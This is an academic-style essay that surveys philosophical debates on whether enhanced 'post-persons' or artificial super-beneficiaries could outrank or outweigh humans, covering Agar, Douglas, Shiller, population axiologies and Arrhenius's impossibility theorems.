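The model has to explain why we usually favour people over animals, and DeGrazia tests it on a well-known case. Four people and a dog are in a sinking lifeboat, and all will drown unless one goes overboard. Nearly everyone, including many defenders of animals, thinks it should be the dog. DeGrazia says the dog would lose less by dying than any of the people would, so we can choose the dog without supposing it has a lower status. He leaves open whether such explanations will work in every case. In the model's favour, he says that it directly explains why cruelty to animals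 is wrong, doesn't give a lower status to human beings who lack the capacities of a person, and doesn't rank us below post-persons.

Douglas objects to that last advantage. He argues that we would prefer enhanced beings not to outrank us because it would be bad for us, and that such a preference isn't evidence of what is morally true. DeGrazia praised his own model for avoiding intuitions distorted by self-serving bias, but he invites the same charge if he adopts it partly because it keeps us from being outranked. Douglas also doubts that a gap in status could be bad from an impartial point of view, because a being that really has higher status than another must have some property that justifies the difference.

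Douglas is right about this, but his objection defeats only one of DeGrazia's reasons. He is also sympathetic to the interests model. The same suspicion applies at least as strongly to Buchanan's view that human beings rank above every other animal and that nothing could rank above them.

### Status as immunity to harm

Douglas connects a being's moral status with its immunity to permissible harm. The more immune a being is, the fewer ways others can harm it without acting wrongly. Most people already think in a similar way. McMahan observes in *Suffering and Moral Status* that they believe animals have a lower status than persons and that killing an animal is therefore less serious than killing a person.

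McMahan argues in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009) that inviolability, or immunity to being sacrificed, comes in degrees. Most people accept that it can be right to kill an innocent person when that is the only way to prevent a vast number of deaths. Agar's example is the sacrifice of a few workers at a nuclear power plant to save a town. On this view, persons are not completely immune to sacrifice, so another being could be more immune than they are.

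Suppose, for illustration, that we may kill one person to save a thousand others but not to save fewer. A post-person might be a being we may not kill even to save a thousand humans. This would not change what humans may do to one another to save other humans. But humans would be less safe in an emergency where either a human or a post-person has to die, because the human would be the one to sacrifice. Humans would lose more if it also became permissible to kill one human to save only ten post-persons.

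Losing immunity could mean losing political power rather than one's life. Douglas (2015), in *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View*, starts from the common belief that adults may keep children out of politics, and may set up democratic institutions that some cognitively disabled adults can't understand. Beings capable of much more sophisticated cooperation might be entitled to replace our institutions with ones too complicated for us to understand. We would then have no effective say in how society was run, even though nobody had wronged us.

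Buchanan doubts both that beings of higher status are possible and that their existence would harm ordinary people. Sandler gives some support to the second doubt. He says that if status depends on a being's own capacities and relationships, enhancing other people takes nothing away from those who stay as they are. Douglas thinks Buchanan's reply fails, because a weak threshold makes room for a higher status without denying that existing persons are equal, and because the political example shows how people could become less immune while keeping every capacity they have now.

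Sandler accepts something similar in response to a reader who asked him to imagine that most chickens had been enhanced to the level of chimpanzees. The ordinary chickens would keep their status but come second when food was scarce. Sandler compares this to population growth, which shrinks each person's fair share without changing anyone's status. He doesn't find that morally problematic in itself. Douglas likewise argues that ordinary people's loss of immunity need not make its overall distribution worse, since the new beings would have a great deal of it.

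Neither point shows that a higher status is likely, and a weak threshold is only a possibility. The political example may not require a higher status. Many people think that children have the same moral status as adults but shouldn't vote because they are not yet competent to. If that explanation is right, beings far more competent than we are could exclude us from politics while being our moral equals.

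### If nothing can outrank a person

If Buchanan or DeGrazia is right that no being can have higher status than a human person, the hundred super-patients in the power-station example would have a collective weight of 100 instead of 1,000, the same as the hundred humans. The mixed population's weight would fall from 1,000 to 500, still five times that of the humans. The larger population and the super-beneficiaries would be unaffected, because their weight never depended on status. So the premise that new beings could outweigh humanity would still hold, provided that they were numerous enough or had enough to gain.

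Douglas makes the same point against the interests model. Enhanced beings with the same moral status as us would probably have more interests than we do, and much stronger ones. Hospitals might then be right to deny us basic treatment to give them sophisticated treatment, and the enhanced might have stronger claims to political influence. He does not see why that would be any better for us than if they had higher moral status.

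If persons have rights that other people's interests don't normally override, as Buchanan thinks, the new beings could have a better claim than us to electricity or hospital beds, but they could not use us in lethal experiments for their own benefit. Similarly, a patient has no right to take a kidney from an unwilling stranger, however much more the patient needs it. Utilitarians recognise no such right except as a useful rule, so even a utilitarian who gave every being equal status would have to approve of the experiment if the new beings gained more from it than the human subjects and everyone else lost.

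## Agar's argument against creating beings with stronger claims

Even a right not to be used in lethal experiments might fail to protect us from beings of higher moral status. People who would never allow a lethal experiment on another person allow such experiments on monkeys, and Agar thinks post-persons might be entitled to treat us the same way. This is his main reason for concluding that we should not create them. His article appeared online in 2012, and the Journal of Medical Ethics printed it in February 2013 with five commentaries. He calls ordinary people "mere persons", and his argument goes roughly like this:

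1. Post-persons would have a higher moral status than mere persons.
2. Beings of higher status may sacrifice beings of lower status, not only to prevent a disaster but also to gain a large benefit.
3. So post-persons could permissibly sacrifice mere persons on many occasions when nobody may do so now.
4. Post-persons would find many such occasions, and mere persons would probably get too little in return to make up for it.
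5. We have no obligation to create post-persons, and if we don't create them, their needs will never arise.
6. So we should not create them, or take a serious risk of doing so.

Agar doesn't claim to be certain of any of this. He compares the risk with climate change, where the industries that emit greenhouse gases provide jobs and profits, but the possible consequences are bad enough to justify cutting emissions before we are sure of them. For the same reason he would limit any cognitive enhancement strong enough that it might produce post-persons by accident.

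In the second step, Agar goes further than McMahan, who discussed only what Agar calls "supreme emergencies", such as the one at the nuclear power plant. Such emergencies are rare, and Agar allows that mere persons might accept being sacrificed first in them if post-persons brought enough scientific progress and economic growth. He worries much more about "supreme opportunities", in which sacrificing someone would bring a great benefit. Humans routinely sacrifice animals for such benefits, including meat and medical research. If post-persons descended from humans and still fell ill, we might be ideal subjects for their experiments, because we would be their close relatives. Digital minds would have no human diseases to study, but another of Agar's examples could apply to them. The futurist Ray Kurzweil predicts that enhanced minds will spread through the universe and turn all its matter and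 energy into material for thinking. Agar points out that this could include human brains and bodies.

### Harm without wrongdoing

Agar assumes that post-persons would treat mere persons exactly as they deserve. He returns to climate change to explain how people could still have a complaint. Suppose that farmland becomes scarce and some people starve even though the authorities share out what is left with perfect fairness. Those people can't complain about the authorities, but they can complain about the earlier generation that caused the shortage. Similarly, a person whom post-persons chose for an experiment would have a complaint against whoever created the post-persons, though not against the post-persons themselves.

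Commenting on Agar in *The perils of post-persons*, Sparrow (2012) agrees that creating post-persons would be foolish but thinks Agar is too optimistic about how they would behave. He thinks the most important question is whether they would be likely to sacrifice us, justly or not. He expects that they would, because humans treat animals badly, including apes that have as good a claim to be persons as many human beings do. Sparrow may well be right about the danger, but his worry, unlike Agar's, would disappear if we could rely on post-persons to do only what is right.

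Crutchfield, in *Engendering Moral Post-persons*, thinks we would have nothing to fear from really good post-persons. Even if they were entitled to sacrifice us, he points out, that would be a reason not to create them only if we could expect them to do it. He imagines people whose moral improvement has raised their status, and he expects them to resemble the best human beings, such as Leopold Socha, a Polish sewer inspector who risked his life to bring food and medicine to Jews hiding from the Nazis in the sewers of Lvov. Socha put other people's interests before his own, so beings at least as good as he was would presumably pass up chances to gain at our expense. Crutchfield answers the objection that they might care only about their equals by arguing that concern for others tends to widen as status rises, since humans look after the interests of more kinds of creature than chimpanzees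 do.

But Socha risked his own life, not somebody else's. A post-person doctor might gladly die for a human being and still think it right to kill one in an experiment that would cure a thousand sick post-persons, because those patients, like the human, are people other than herself. Agar's post-persons also need not be kinder than we are. He distinguishes improving a being's moral dispositions from raising its status, and his post-persons get their status from superior reasoning.

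In *We Must Create Beings with Moral Standing Superior to Our Own*, Vojin Rakić (2015) would create post-persons only if they always acted on their moral beliefs. He expects such post-persons to be even more reluctant to wipe us out than we are to wipe out chimpanzees or dogs, though he doesn't rule out that they would sacrifice some of us. If they did decide to annihilate us, he argues, their decision would be morally better than our wish to survive, because their moral judgment would be better than ours. He concludes that we have a duty to create them because we have a duty to improve our moral judgments.

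That conclusion doesn't follow. A better judge can still be wrong in a particular case, and we don't judge better ourselves just by creating a better judge. More importantly, Agar already accepts that post-persons would decide rightly once they existed, but he denies that we should create a situation in which the right decision is to kill us.

### Does higher status permit sacrifice?

Agar's second step is the most doubtful part of his argument. He observes that we may kill a few people to prevent a catastrophe but not to gain a benefit. Medical researchers, for example, may not kill a person in an experiment, however valuable the results. Agar considers two explanations for this protection. Persons may have it because of something about themselves, such as their ability to reason about what to do. They would then keep it after post-persons arrived, since nobody would become less able to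 reason. Or persons may have it because nobody involved has a higher status, in which case they would lose it in any dealings with post-persons.

Agar prefers the second explanation because it fits the differences in status we already know about. We may feed carrots to rabbits, and most people think we may experiment on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases. But the first explanation fits these examples equally well, because carrots can't feel anything and monkeys can't reason about what to do as persons can. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a case where one being can reason this way and another has higher status, and no such case is known.

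A case involving only sheep counts against the second explanation. Suppose vets could find a treatment for a disease of wild sheep by killing a few of them in an experiment, and no human would benefit. No one affected has a higher status than the sheep, so if having no superior protected a being from sacrifice, the experiment would be as wrong as killing a person for medical research. Most people who accept animal experiments would presumably allow it. Having no superior is therefore not enough to protect a being, and persons' capacities must be at least part of what protects them. Agar could reply that a being needs both the right capacities and the highest status, but he would have to explain why the capacities alone are not enough.

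Hauskeller (2013), in *The moral status of post-persons*, doubts that moral status is anything beyond the capacities it refers to, and regards it mostly as shorthand for differences in capacity that seem morally relevant. A rock has no status because it can't feel or think, so nothing we do can hurt it. If he is right, whether harming a being is justified depends on what it can feel and what it would lose. A human in a lethal experiment would suffer the same pain and lose the same future whether or not post-persons existed, so their existence could not by itself make the experiment permissible. Hauskeller concludes that we would not be wrong to create post-persons even if they had a higher status.

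Any difference in status between post-persons and us might also be too small to matter much. Agar says Douglas suggested to him that it might then matter morally only in supreme emergencies. Agar replies that the known gaps in status, between rocks and animals and between animals and persons, make a great difference to how we may treat something. He recalls the Spanish school, where the introductory and intermediate classes learn quite different things, even if the best introductory student knows almost as much as the weakest intermediate student. But the classes learn different things because the school has decided to divide its students that way, which doesn't show how much a further division in moral status would matter.

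The bioethicist David Wasserman questioned whether we should defer to beings who reason better than we do, and Agar (2013) addresses his objection in *Still afraid of needy post-persons*. Wasserman finds Agar's faith in moral expertise extreme, even for someone who believes in objective moral truths. Agar cites the philosopher Michael Smith in support, but Smith pointed only to people's gradual agreement on questions such as slavery, women's rights and democracy. On all three, people came to reject rankings that their ancestors had accepted. That is poor evidence that wiser beings will discover a new rank above ours. If anything, it suggests that they might stop ranking persons. Wasserman also doubts that post-persons would claim a higher status in good faith, and that the burden of their needs would make it wrong to create them.

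### Could the losers be compensated?

Even if Agar is right about sacrifice, mere persons might gain more from post-persons than they lost. Douglas uses "compensation" to mean benefits to the person harmed that leave him no worse off overall. Nobody could compensate a person who has died in an experiment, but everyone could receive something in return for running a greater risk. Suppose each of us had a one in a thousand chance of dying in an experiment and losing forty years of life. The expected loss would be about two weeks. If the research lengthened each survivor's life by a year, almost everyone would live longer, and the risk would have been worth taking for all of us beforehand.

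Agar doesn't expect anything like this to happen. Monkeys have suffered in research on Parkinson's disease, but he says we would give them the resulting treatments only after all human patients had received them. Nor would we use new building techniques to make sheep's surroundings more stimulating while some humans needed better housing. A lower status seems to protect a being from harm better than it secures benefits, so he thinks post-persons would help us only after all their own needs were met. Our best hope would be for technology to make resources plentiful enough for everyone.

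Douglas replies that Agar overlooks his own assumption that post-persons would never mistreat us. Rhesus monkeys are probably worse off because humans exist, but humans often mistreat them. The proper comparison is with an imaginary world where humans treat animals only in morally permissible ways. It isn't clear that animals would be worse off there than in a world without humans. That depends on how much compensation is morally required for permissible harms, which Agar doesn't discuss.

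Douglas is right that we can't infer our own prospects just from how monkeys fare. But his reply works less well against the example of Parkinson's disease, since Agar thinks humans are right to put human patients first. Post-persons could likewise put us last without mistreating us. Even so, we could receive many benefits long before post-persons had everything they wanted, because knowledge doesn't run out when others use it and some treatments are cheap to make once discovered. We probably wouldn't get scarce goods, such as land or a surgeon's time, that early.

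### What the post-persons gain

Ingmar Persson accepts that post-persons are possible, but thinks Agar is biased in favour of mere persons. In *Is Agar biased against 'post-persons'?*, Persson (2013) points out that if creating post-persons leaves mere persons worse off, that is bad for mere persons but not necessarily bad overall. It would be bad overall only if the benefits to post-persons did not outweigh the burdens on everyone else, and he doesn't think Agar has shown this.

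Suppose that a hundred humans would each lose 20 units of welfare if we created fifty post-persons, each with a life worth 100 units. The humans would lose 2,000 units in total and the post-persons would gain 5,000. Counting both gives a net gain of 3,000, even if post-persons get no extra weight for their status. But on the view that good new lives don't count in favour of creating them, there is only the loss of 2,000.

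Agar says that the benefits to post-persons would not make up for the harms to others, but he doesn't compare the two. His reply to Persson would have to be based on the claim that we have no obligation to create post-persons, which depends on disputed principles of population ethics. Even if that claim is true, we could still have good reasons to create them, just as there are good reasons to write a symphony though nobody is obliged to. In his 2015 paper, Douglas complains that many critics of enhancement work hard to show that there are reasons against it but do little to show that there are none in favour, and the same complaint applies to Agar.

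Agar could answer that a reason too weak to create an obligation is also too weak to justify seriously harming others. I may have an excellent reason to paint a mural, but that doesn't entitle me to paint it on your wall without permission. Yet people do accept some harm for optional benefits. A city may build a concert hall even though the extra traffic will probably kill somebody eventually. Building the hall is easier to justify than creating post-persons, because the risk is small and the people who bear it may enjoy the concerts.

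In his reply to Agar, Douglas imagines a world containing all the animals that exist now but no persons, and a godlike observer who must decide whether to add persons to it. The animals would be worse off, without compensation, but many of the persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas doesn't think the observer would clearly be wrong to create them. We might likewise have reason to create post-persons, whose lives could be much more fulfilling than any of ours. The example makes it harder to assume that harm to existing beings must decide the question. But the observer is an outsider with nothing to lose, while we would be deciding from the animals' position. This difference raises a question about partiality, namely whether we are entitled to give our own losses extra weight.

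Douglas notes that if existing people became post-persons, rather than creating them, and remained the same individuals, they would benefit from the change, not least because others could no longer sacrifice them so easily. Agar could not dismiss these benefits by saying that we have no duty to create anyone, because nobody new would come into existence. If everyone became a post-person, there would also be no mere persons left to sacrifice. But Crutchfield has argued that moral enhancement could change someone so much that he would no longer be the same person. In that case the benefits would go to somebody new, and the original person would be lost.

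### The distribution of immunity

A numerical example can test Douglas's claim that post-persons need not worsen the overall distribution of immunity. Suppose immunity could be measured, and each of a hundred humans has 10 units. Fifty post-persons then arrive with 20 units each, and every human's immunity drops to 8. The total rises from 1,000 to 1,800 and the average from 10 to 12, so the distribution has improved by both measures.

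But the humans used to have as much immunity as everyone else, and now they have less than half as much as the post-persons. Someone who cares about equality might therefore think the new distribution is worse. So might someone who cares most about those with the least immunity, since the lowest score has fallen from 10 to 8. The second objection fails once we add animals to the scale, because they already have much less immunity than we do. The lowest score would be theirs, and it would fall only if post-persons made greater use of them too.

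A better reply to Douglas is that we value immunity because it protects us, and a being that never exists needs no protection. If we create fifty new post-persons, their 1,000 units meet a need we created along with them, while the humans lose protection they already relied on. Agar's remark that we avoid creating post-persons' needs by not creating them applies well here. It applies much less well if existing people become post-persons, since they already need protection and would get more of it.

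### A child whose needs come first

Wasserman called his commentary *Devoured by our own children*, and having a child is the most familiar example of creating someone whose needs will take precedence over one's own. A couple might know that any child they have will need constant care, which will take up nearly all their time and money for the rest of their lives, and decide not to have one. Few people would say they had wronged anybody. It would also be unfair to accuse them of thinking that such a child's needs don't matter, since they decided against having one because they knew they would have to meet those needs. Agar can say the same about post-persons, which partly answers Persson. Someone can consider what she would lose by creating a being and not be prejudiced against beings of that kind.

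However, the couple would also have been free to have the child, whereas Agar thinks it would be wrong to create post-persons. The difference might be that parents accept special duties that fall only on them, because the child is theirs. A post-person's claims would come from its status, so its makers would impose duties on everyone, including people who had voted against creating it. The rest of us would therefore have much stronger grounds to object than neighbours have to object to a birth.

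The older children in a family are in a position closer to ours, because they have no say in whether their parents have another baby, and they may lose attention, space and money as a result. Most people still don't think it is wrong to have the baby, though they would if the older children were likely to die for its sake. No child is entitled to such a sacrifice. Parents may have to give up sleep, savings and careers for a child, but they don't have to submit to lethal experiments, because the child has the same moral status as the rest of the family and its needs come first only because it is dependent. The analogy therefore supports Agar's conclusion only if he is right that a higher moral status would permit such sacrifices.

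Rakić suggests that post-persons would probably recognise an additional duty to respect our rights, because they would owe their existence to our choice. He considers a comparison with someone conceived through rape, who might feel no debt to her mother for being born, and replies that her mother did not choose to have her, whereas we would choose to create post-persons. But when parents choose to have a child, we usually think the choice gives them duties to the child, rather than giving the child duties to them. Any gratitude a grown child owes her parents is mostly for the care she received. What post-persons owed us, if anything, would probably depend on how we had treated them after creating them.

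Finally, a baby can't survive unless somebody looks after it, but post-persons might be able to look after themselves. Agar calls them needy because their needs would take precedence over ours in a conflict, not because they would be helpless. If they lived on a planet as remote as the colony imagined earlier, no such conflict would arise, and Agar's argument would give us no reason against creating them.

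## Views on which new good lives make the world better

Persson objected that Agar counted what humans would lose to post-persons but not what the post-persons would gain. To count both, we need a way to compare worlds that contain different people and different numbers of people. A theory that does this, called a population axiology, ranks populations as better or worse but leaves open whether anyone has a duty to bring about the better ones. Several popular axiologies rank a world of super-beneficiaries above a world of humans, even if making room for them leaves no humans.

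### Four ways to value a population

Suppose a population has *n* members, with lifetime welfare *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and so on up to *w*<sub>n</sub>. A life at zero is neither good nor bad for the one who lives it. Four well-known views calculate the value of the population as follows:

| View | Value of the population |
|---|---|
| Total | *w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub> |
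| Average | (*w*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub> + … + *w*<sub>n</sub>) / *n* |
| Prioritarian | *g*(*w*<sub>1</sub>) + *g*(*w*<sub>2</sub>) + … + *g*(*w*<sub>n</sub>) |
| Critical-level | (*w*<sub>1</sub> − *c*) + (*w*<sub>2</sub> − *c*) + … + (*w*<sub>n</sub> − *c*) |

On the average view, adding a good life makes the world worse if its welfare is below the average. Prioritarians think a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they sum a function *g* of welfare that rises more and more slowly, such as the square root. With the square root, raising someone from 0 to 1 adds 1 to the sum, as does raising someone from 81 to 100. The critical-level view subtracts a fixed amount *c* from the welfare of every life, so a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above *c*.

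The philosopher Frank Hong (2024) tests such views on a case of replacement, in which the resources that support one happy human at welfare 1 could instead support ten super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 each. We can suppose the choice comes before the human is born, so nobody has to die.

On the total view, the value of these lives rises from 1 to 1,000. A prioritarian who takes the square root of each being's welfare counts a super-beneficiary's 100 as 10, so the sum rises from 1 to 100. On the average view, the result depends on who else exists. If ten super-beneficiaries replace one human in a population of 100 humans at welfare 1, the average rises from 1 to about 10.

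On the critical-level view, the human contributes 1 − *c* and the super-beneficiaries together contribute 1,000 − 10*c*, which is more as long as *c* is below 111. A critical level above 111 would rule out the replacement, but it would be an odd way to defend humanity. A happy human life makes the world worse if *c* is above 1, and a super-beneficiary's life does too if *c* is above 100, so the best world would be an empty one.

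### From one replacement to everyone

"Better than" is usually thought to be transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. A series of worlds could start with 100 humans and replace one more human at each step, ending with 1,000 super-beneficiaries and no humans. If every step is an improvement, transitivity implies that the last world is better than the first.

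| View | 100 humans | One human replaced | Everyone replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 1,099 | 100,000 |
| Average | 1 | 10.1 | 100 |
| Prioritarian, using the square root | 100 | 199 | 10,000 |
| Critical-level, with *c* = 0.5 | 50 | 1,044.5 | 99,500 |

Each formula gives every population a number, so we could have compared the first world with the last directly. The steps matter more for people without a formula. Anyone who thinks such a replacement is an improvement no matter how many humans have already been replaced has to accept that replacing everybody is better than replacing nobody.

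On the total, prioritarian and critical-level views, a life contributes the same amount whoever else exists, so if the first replacement is an improvement, the hundredth is too, even though it removes the last human. On the average view, every replacement is an improvement, but the gains shrink from about 9 for the first to about 0.1 for the last. Hong's own theory, which gives priority to worse-off groups, can rule out the later replacements. On a strong person-affecting view, even the first is not an improvement, because nobody is better off for it.

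Another way to resist replacing humans is to deny that welfare above the level of a happy human life adds value. Suppose that a life at 100 counts for no more than a human life at 1. The ten super-beneficiaries that one human's resources could support would still count for 10 and the human for 1, so replacement would still be better on this view because it creates more lives. We would be indifferent only if those resources supported just one super-beneficiary.

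Capping the value of numbers doesn't help either. *Value and population size* (Hurka 1983) starts from the common thought that extra people add more value to a small population than to a large one. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made this "variable-value" view precise by multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows with the population but never passes a ceiling. The first person might add 1 to the factor, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, with a ceiling of 10. The value of our 100 humans is then about 10. Replacing one raises it to about 101, and replacing them all raises it to about 1,000. The view favours every replacement because each one increases both the average and the number of lives.

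This view is even less favorable to humans once the super-beneficiaries exist. Adding 100 happy humans to the 1,000 super-beneficiaries would make the world worse, even if it harmed no one. The average would fall from 100 to 91, and the value of the world from about 1,000 to about 910.

### The case for making way

Shulman and Bostrom observe that many views that value creating good new lives would count failing to create super-beneficiaries as an existential catastrophe. These figures help explain why, since on the total view the world of 100 humans has only a thousandth of the value that the same resources could have produced.

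Derek Shiller's 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that once we can design artificial creatures who live significantly better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them. Shiller assumes that we will be able to give artificial minds any morally relevant trait that natural minds have, and that it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty and ageing.

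He relies on none of the four formulas and begins with the widely held belief that we should not make future generations much worse off for a small gain to ourselves. That belief seems true even when our choice affects who those generations will be. The people who suffer most from climate change may owe their existence to the policies that caused it, because different policies would have led different people to meet and have children. Most of us still think those policies are wrong.

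Shiller argues that if we accept this principle against lowering future well-being, we should also accept a principle of beneficence: we should make future generations much better off when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice, even if that changes who they are. When a choice determines who will exist, we can't spare particular people a loss, so following either principle means choosing a population with higher well-being over one with lower. Shiller adds that most large policies will both help and harm the distant future, so if only the harm counted, we would have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

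Replacing ourselves would be one way to make future generations much better off. Shiller compares it with the bioethicist Julian Savulescu's principle that parents should choose, from the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life. Shiller rules out force and suicide. Humanity could die out over several generations as people had fewer children or chose artificial ones, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He calls this "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species", but does not say that we have a duty to do it or that anyone should be barred from having children.

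He answers the objection that imperfections make our lives better by saying that we could give artificial creatures whatever imperfections are good for them. We could improve humans instead, but he thinks it will probably be easier to design new beings than to repair bodies that nobody designed to be repaired, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and space. If the world would be poorer without our species, he thinks small communities of humans would be enough to preserve the world's diversity. He adds that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do.

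One strength of Shiller's argument is that it doesn't assume a larger population is better. Suppose the future will contain ten billion beings whatever we do, and we can choose only whether they live at welfare 1 or at welfare 100. The total, average, prioritarian and critical-level views all favour the second option. Objecting that the total view favours larger populations therefore doesn't undermine this version of the argument.

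His step from not harming the future to benefiting it is weaker. Someone might condemn climate damage because it will force people to live below a decent standard, whoever those people turn out to be. Happy humans live above that standard, so this view doesn't require us to prefer super-beneficiaries to humans. The requirement that we sacrifice little also matters a great deal, because many people would count it as a serious loss to have no human grandchildren, or to see everything they had worked for pass to beings of another kind. If Agar is right about what such beings could do to us, the sacrifice would be greater still.

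Shiller accepts that his argument may lead people to reject one of its assumptions rather than accept its conclusion. He suggests that they could deny that we can create artificial minds or know that we have, deny that anything could replace what is valuable in us, or deny that we owe much to future generations.

### Very many very small lives

The best-known objection to the total view is that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion. His original statement, quoted in *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), is that for any population of at least ten billion people, all with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, while two hundred trillion people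 at welfare 0.01 have a total of two trillion.

Prioritarians reach this conclusion with an even smaller population. If a life's value is the square root of its welfare, a life with a hundredth of a happy human's welfare has a tenth of its value. The average view avoids the conclusion because the larger population has a much lower average. The critical-level view also avoids it if *c* is high enough, because lives below *c* reduce a population's value.

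We can also reach the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming the total view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* explains. Suppose 100 people live at welfare 100. Adding 100 people at welfare 20, without affecting anyone else, does not seem to make things worse. It would seem better for all 200 people to have welfare 65, since they would be equal and their average welfare would rise from 60 to 65. So 200 people at 65 are better than 100 people at 100, provided that we can compare all these populations. Repeating the two steps eventually leads to a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living.

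Digital minds could make the Repugnant Conclusion a practical matter, since tiny minds may turn out to produce the most welfare from given resources. Suppose that the resources for one human could run a million minds, each at welfare 0.01. Their welfare would total 10,000, compared with 1,000 for the ten super-beneficiaries and 1 for the human. On the total view, the tiny minds should then replace the super-beneficiaries, just as the super-beneficiaries should replace the human. The tiny minds might need very little machinery. Shulman and Bostrom note that many theories of consciousness, when stated precisely enough to apply to computers, seem to count extremely simple systems as conscious.

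In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) discusses a version of the problem that involves insects. Utilitarianism implies that we should create a population of ants rather than a population of humans if the ants would have more pleasure in total and other things are equal. He extends the argument to microbes and AI systems. He thinks the best future population is more likely to consist of far more and far smaller beings, or of far fewer and far larger ones, than of a larger number of beings like us. Super-beneficiaries with large minds would be among the fewer, larger beings.

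A large enough population of very small minds can matter more than we do even if its members probably feel nothing. Sebo calls this "Pascal's bugging". For example, a trillion simple programs, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being sentient and a welfare of 0.01 if it is, have a total expected welfare of 10,000, as much as 10,000 happy humans. Sebo mentions that we could avoid such results by discounting extremely small probabilities.

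He thinks utilitarians should accept the rebugnant conclusion in theory but may often be able to avoid it in practice. We know much less about how to give good lives to insects than to humans, partly because many small animals have huge numbers of young, most of which soon die. Humanity may also have to survive if the distant future is to contain many good lives of any kind. He therefore guesses that utilitarianism does not require us to prioritize creating insects in the near future, though it does require us to consider them much more than we do.

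These considerations are weaker against digital minds. Sebo concedes that both could lose their force as our knowledge and power grow, and the people who design a mind have much more control over its life than anyone has over an ant's. He thinks a large network of artificial minds could plausibly contain a much larger population, with much better lives, than space stations full of humans and animals. The need to keep humanity going might also disappear once those minds could look after themselves. The strongest remaining practical defence is his advice that utilitarians follow a mixture of principles, including respect for rights and relationships, and not make such momentous decisions by classical utilitarian reasoning alone.

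### What the impossibility results prove

The total view is hard to reject because the other views also have unacceptable implications. The average view implies that adding a tormented being can be better than adding happy ones, which is arguably worse than the Repugnant Conclusion. If 100 happy humans at welfare 1 joined our 1,000 super-beneficiaries, the average would fall from 100 to 91. If one tormented being at welfare −500 joined them instead, it would fall only to 99.4. Arrhenius (2000), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, calls this the Sadistic Conclusion and shows that variable-value and critical-level views imply it too. With a critical level of 0.5, for example, adding a thousand good lives at 0.01 is worse than adding one terrible life at −100.

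Variable-value views may not keep their advantage over the total view. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson (2024) fitted two leading versions to plausible assumptions about how many people will ever live and how well off they are. They also required both versions to satisfy a very weak form of the principle that adding good lives does not make things worse. The results were nearly the same as the total view. Anyone who rejects the total view only because of the Repugnant Conclusion should find the conclusions of these two views just as repugnant.

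Arrhenius proved that the trouble is not confined to the views philosophers have happened to propose. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, gives a later version of the proof, which shows that, given some assumptions about welfare and value, no population axiology can meet five conditions, roughly as follows:

- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in one of them has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the other, the first is better.
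- Giving enough people excellent lives instead of poor ones can make up for a slight loss to one person.
- Raising enough worse-off people to nearly the level of someone better off can make up for a slight loss to that person.
- For some number of lives at some level of suffering, adding any number of good lives is at least as good as adding those lives.
- Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of lives barely worth living.

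The total view violates the last condition. Ten billion super-beneficiaries at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion. A world with a billion minds in torment at −100 and two hundred trillion tiny minds at 0.01 has a total of 1.9 trillion, so it is better according to the total view. Arrhenius calls this implication the Very Repugnant Conclusion. The average view violates the fourth condition, as do critical-level views on which some good lives make the world worse.

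The theorem doesn't show which condition to give up, or that the total view is correct. Greaves (2017) says in *Population axiology* that choosing an axiology appears to be a choice of which intuition one is least unwilling to give up. Arrhenius concludes, more strongly, that we seem forced to accept that no moral theory can be justified. This goes beyond what he has proved. If his proof's assumptions hold, the conditions can't all be true, but a theory that rejects one of them could still be justified if we had good enough reasons to reject that condition.

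We might instead question the proof's assumptions, such as that "better than" is transitive. Arrhenius replies that he can reconstruct his theorems without that assumption, in terms of what we ought to choose, but then in some situations every available choice is wrong. The earlier theorem also assumed that we can compare any two populations, but the later one does not.

Another assumption is that a finite series of small steps can lead from an excellent life down to a barely good one. A theory can satisfy all five conditions if it denies this and holds that the best things in life are worth more than any amount of lesser things. On such a theory, no number of tiny minds with faint pleasures could be worth as much as a person who has love and knowledge. But if super-beneficiaries enjoyed goods as far above love and knowledge as those are above faint pleasures, no number of human lives could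 match one of theirs.

None of the five conditions refers to humans, so the theorem isn't a direct argument for or against replacing them. But it does affect how we should argue about replacement. Any axiology that satisfies the proof's assumptions violates at least one condition that seems obviously true, so people who hold such an axiology, including defenders of the total view, can't dismiss a rival just by pointing to one terrible implication.

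### Is the aversion evidence or bias?

Most people feel that a world without humans would be worse, however happy its inhabitants were. Shiller thinks this feeling comes from an attachment to our own species, which he compares to biases in favour of one's own sex or race. Sebo says we should expect some correct moral conclusions to seem implausible because of self-interest, speciesism, a preference for the status quo and insensitivity to large numbers.

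These explanations fit some cases better than others. Self-interest might explain why we dislike being replaced, but not why the Repugnant Conclusion seems wrong, since we have nothing to lose in a comparison of two imaginary populations. Insensitivity to numbers might explain our reaction to two hundred trillion tiny lives. It explains much less well why we object to replacing one human with ten super-beneficiaries, though we may find it hard to imagine how good a life at welfare 100 would be.

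We can test how much of the aversion depends on which group we belong to by imagining other groups. Sebo points out that a human-like population would look repugnant to a few much larger beings, and like a utility monster to a vast number of much smaller ones. Or suppose a species of contented lizards on a distant planet chose, over many generations, to have fewer young and leave the planet to much happier successors. Many of us might feel some regret for the lizards but doubt that the planet had become worse. If so, our horror at the human case comes partly from being the ones who disappear.

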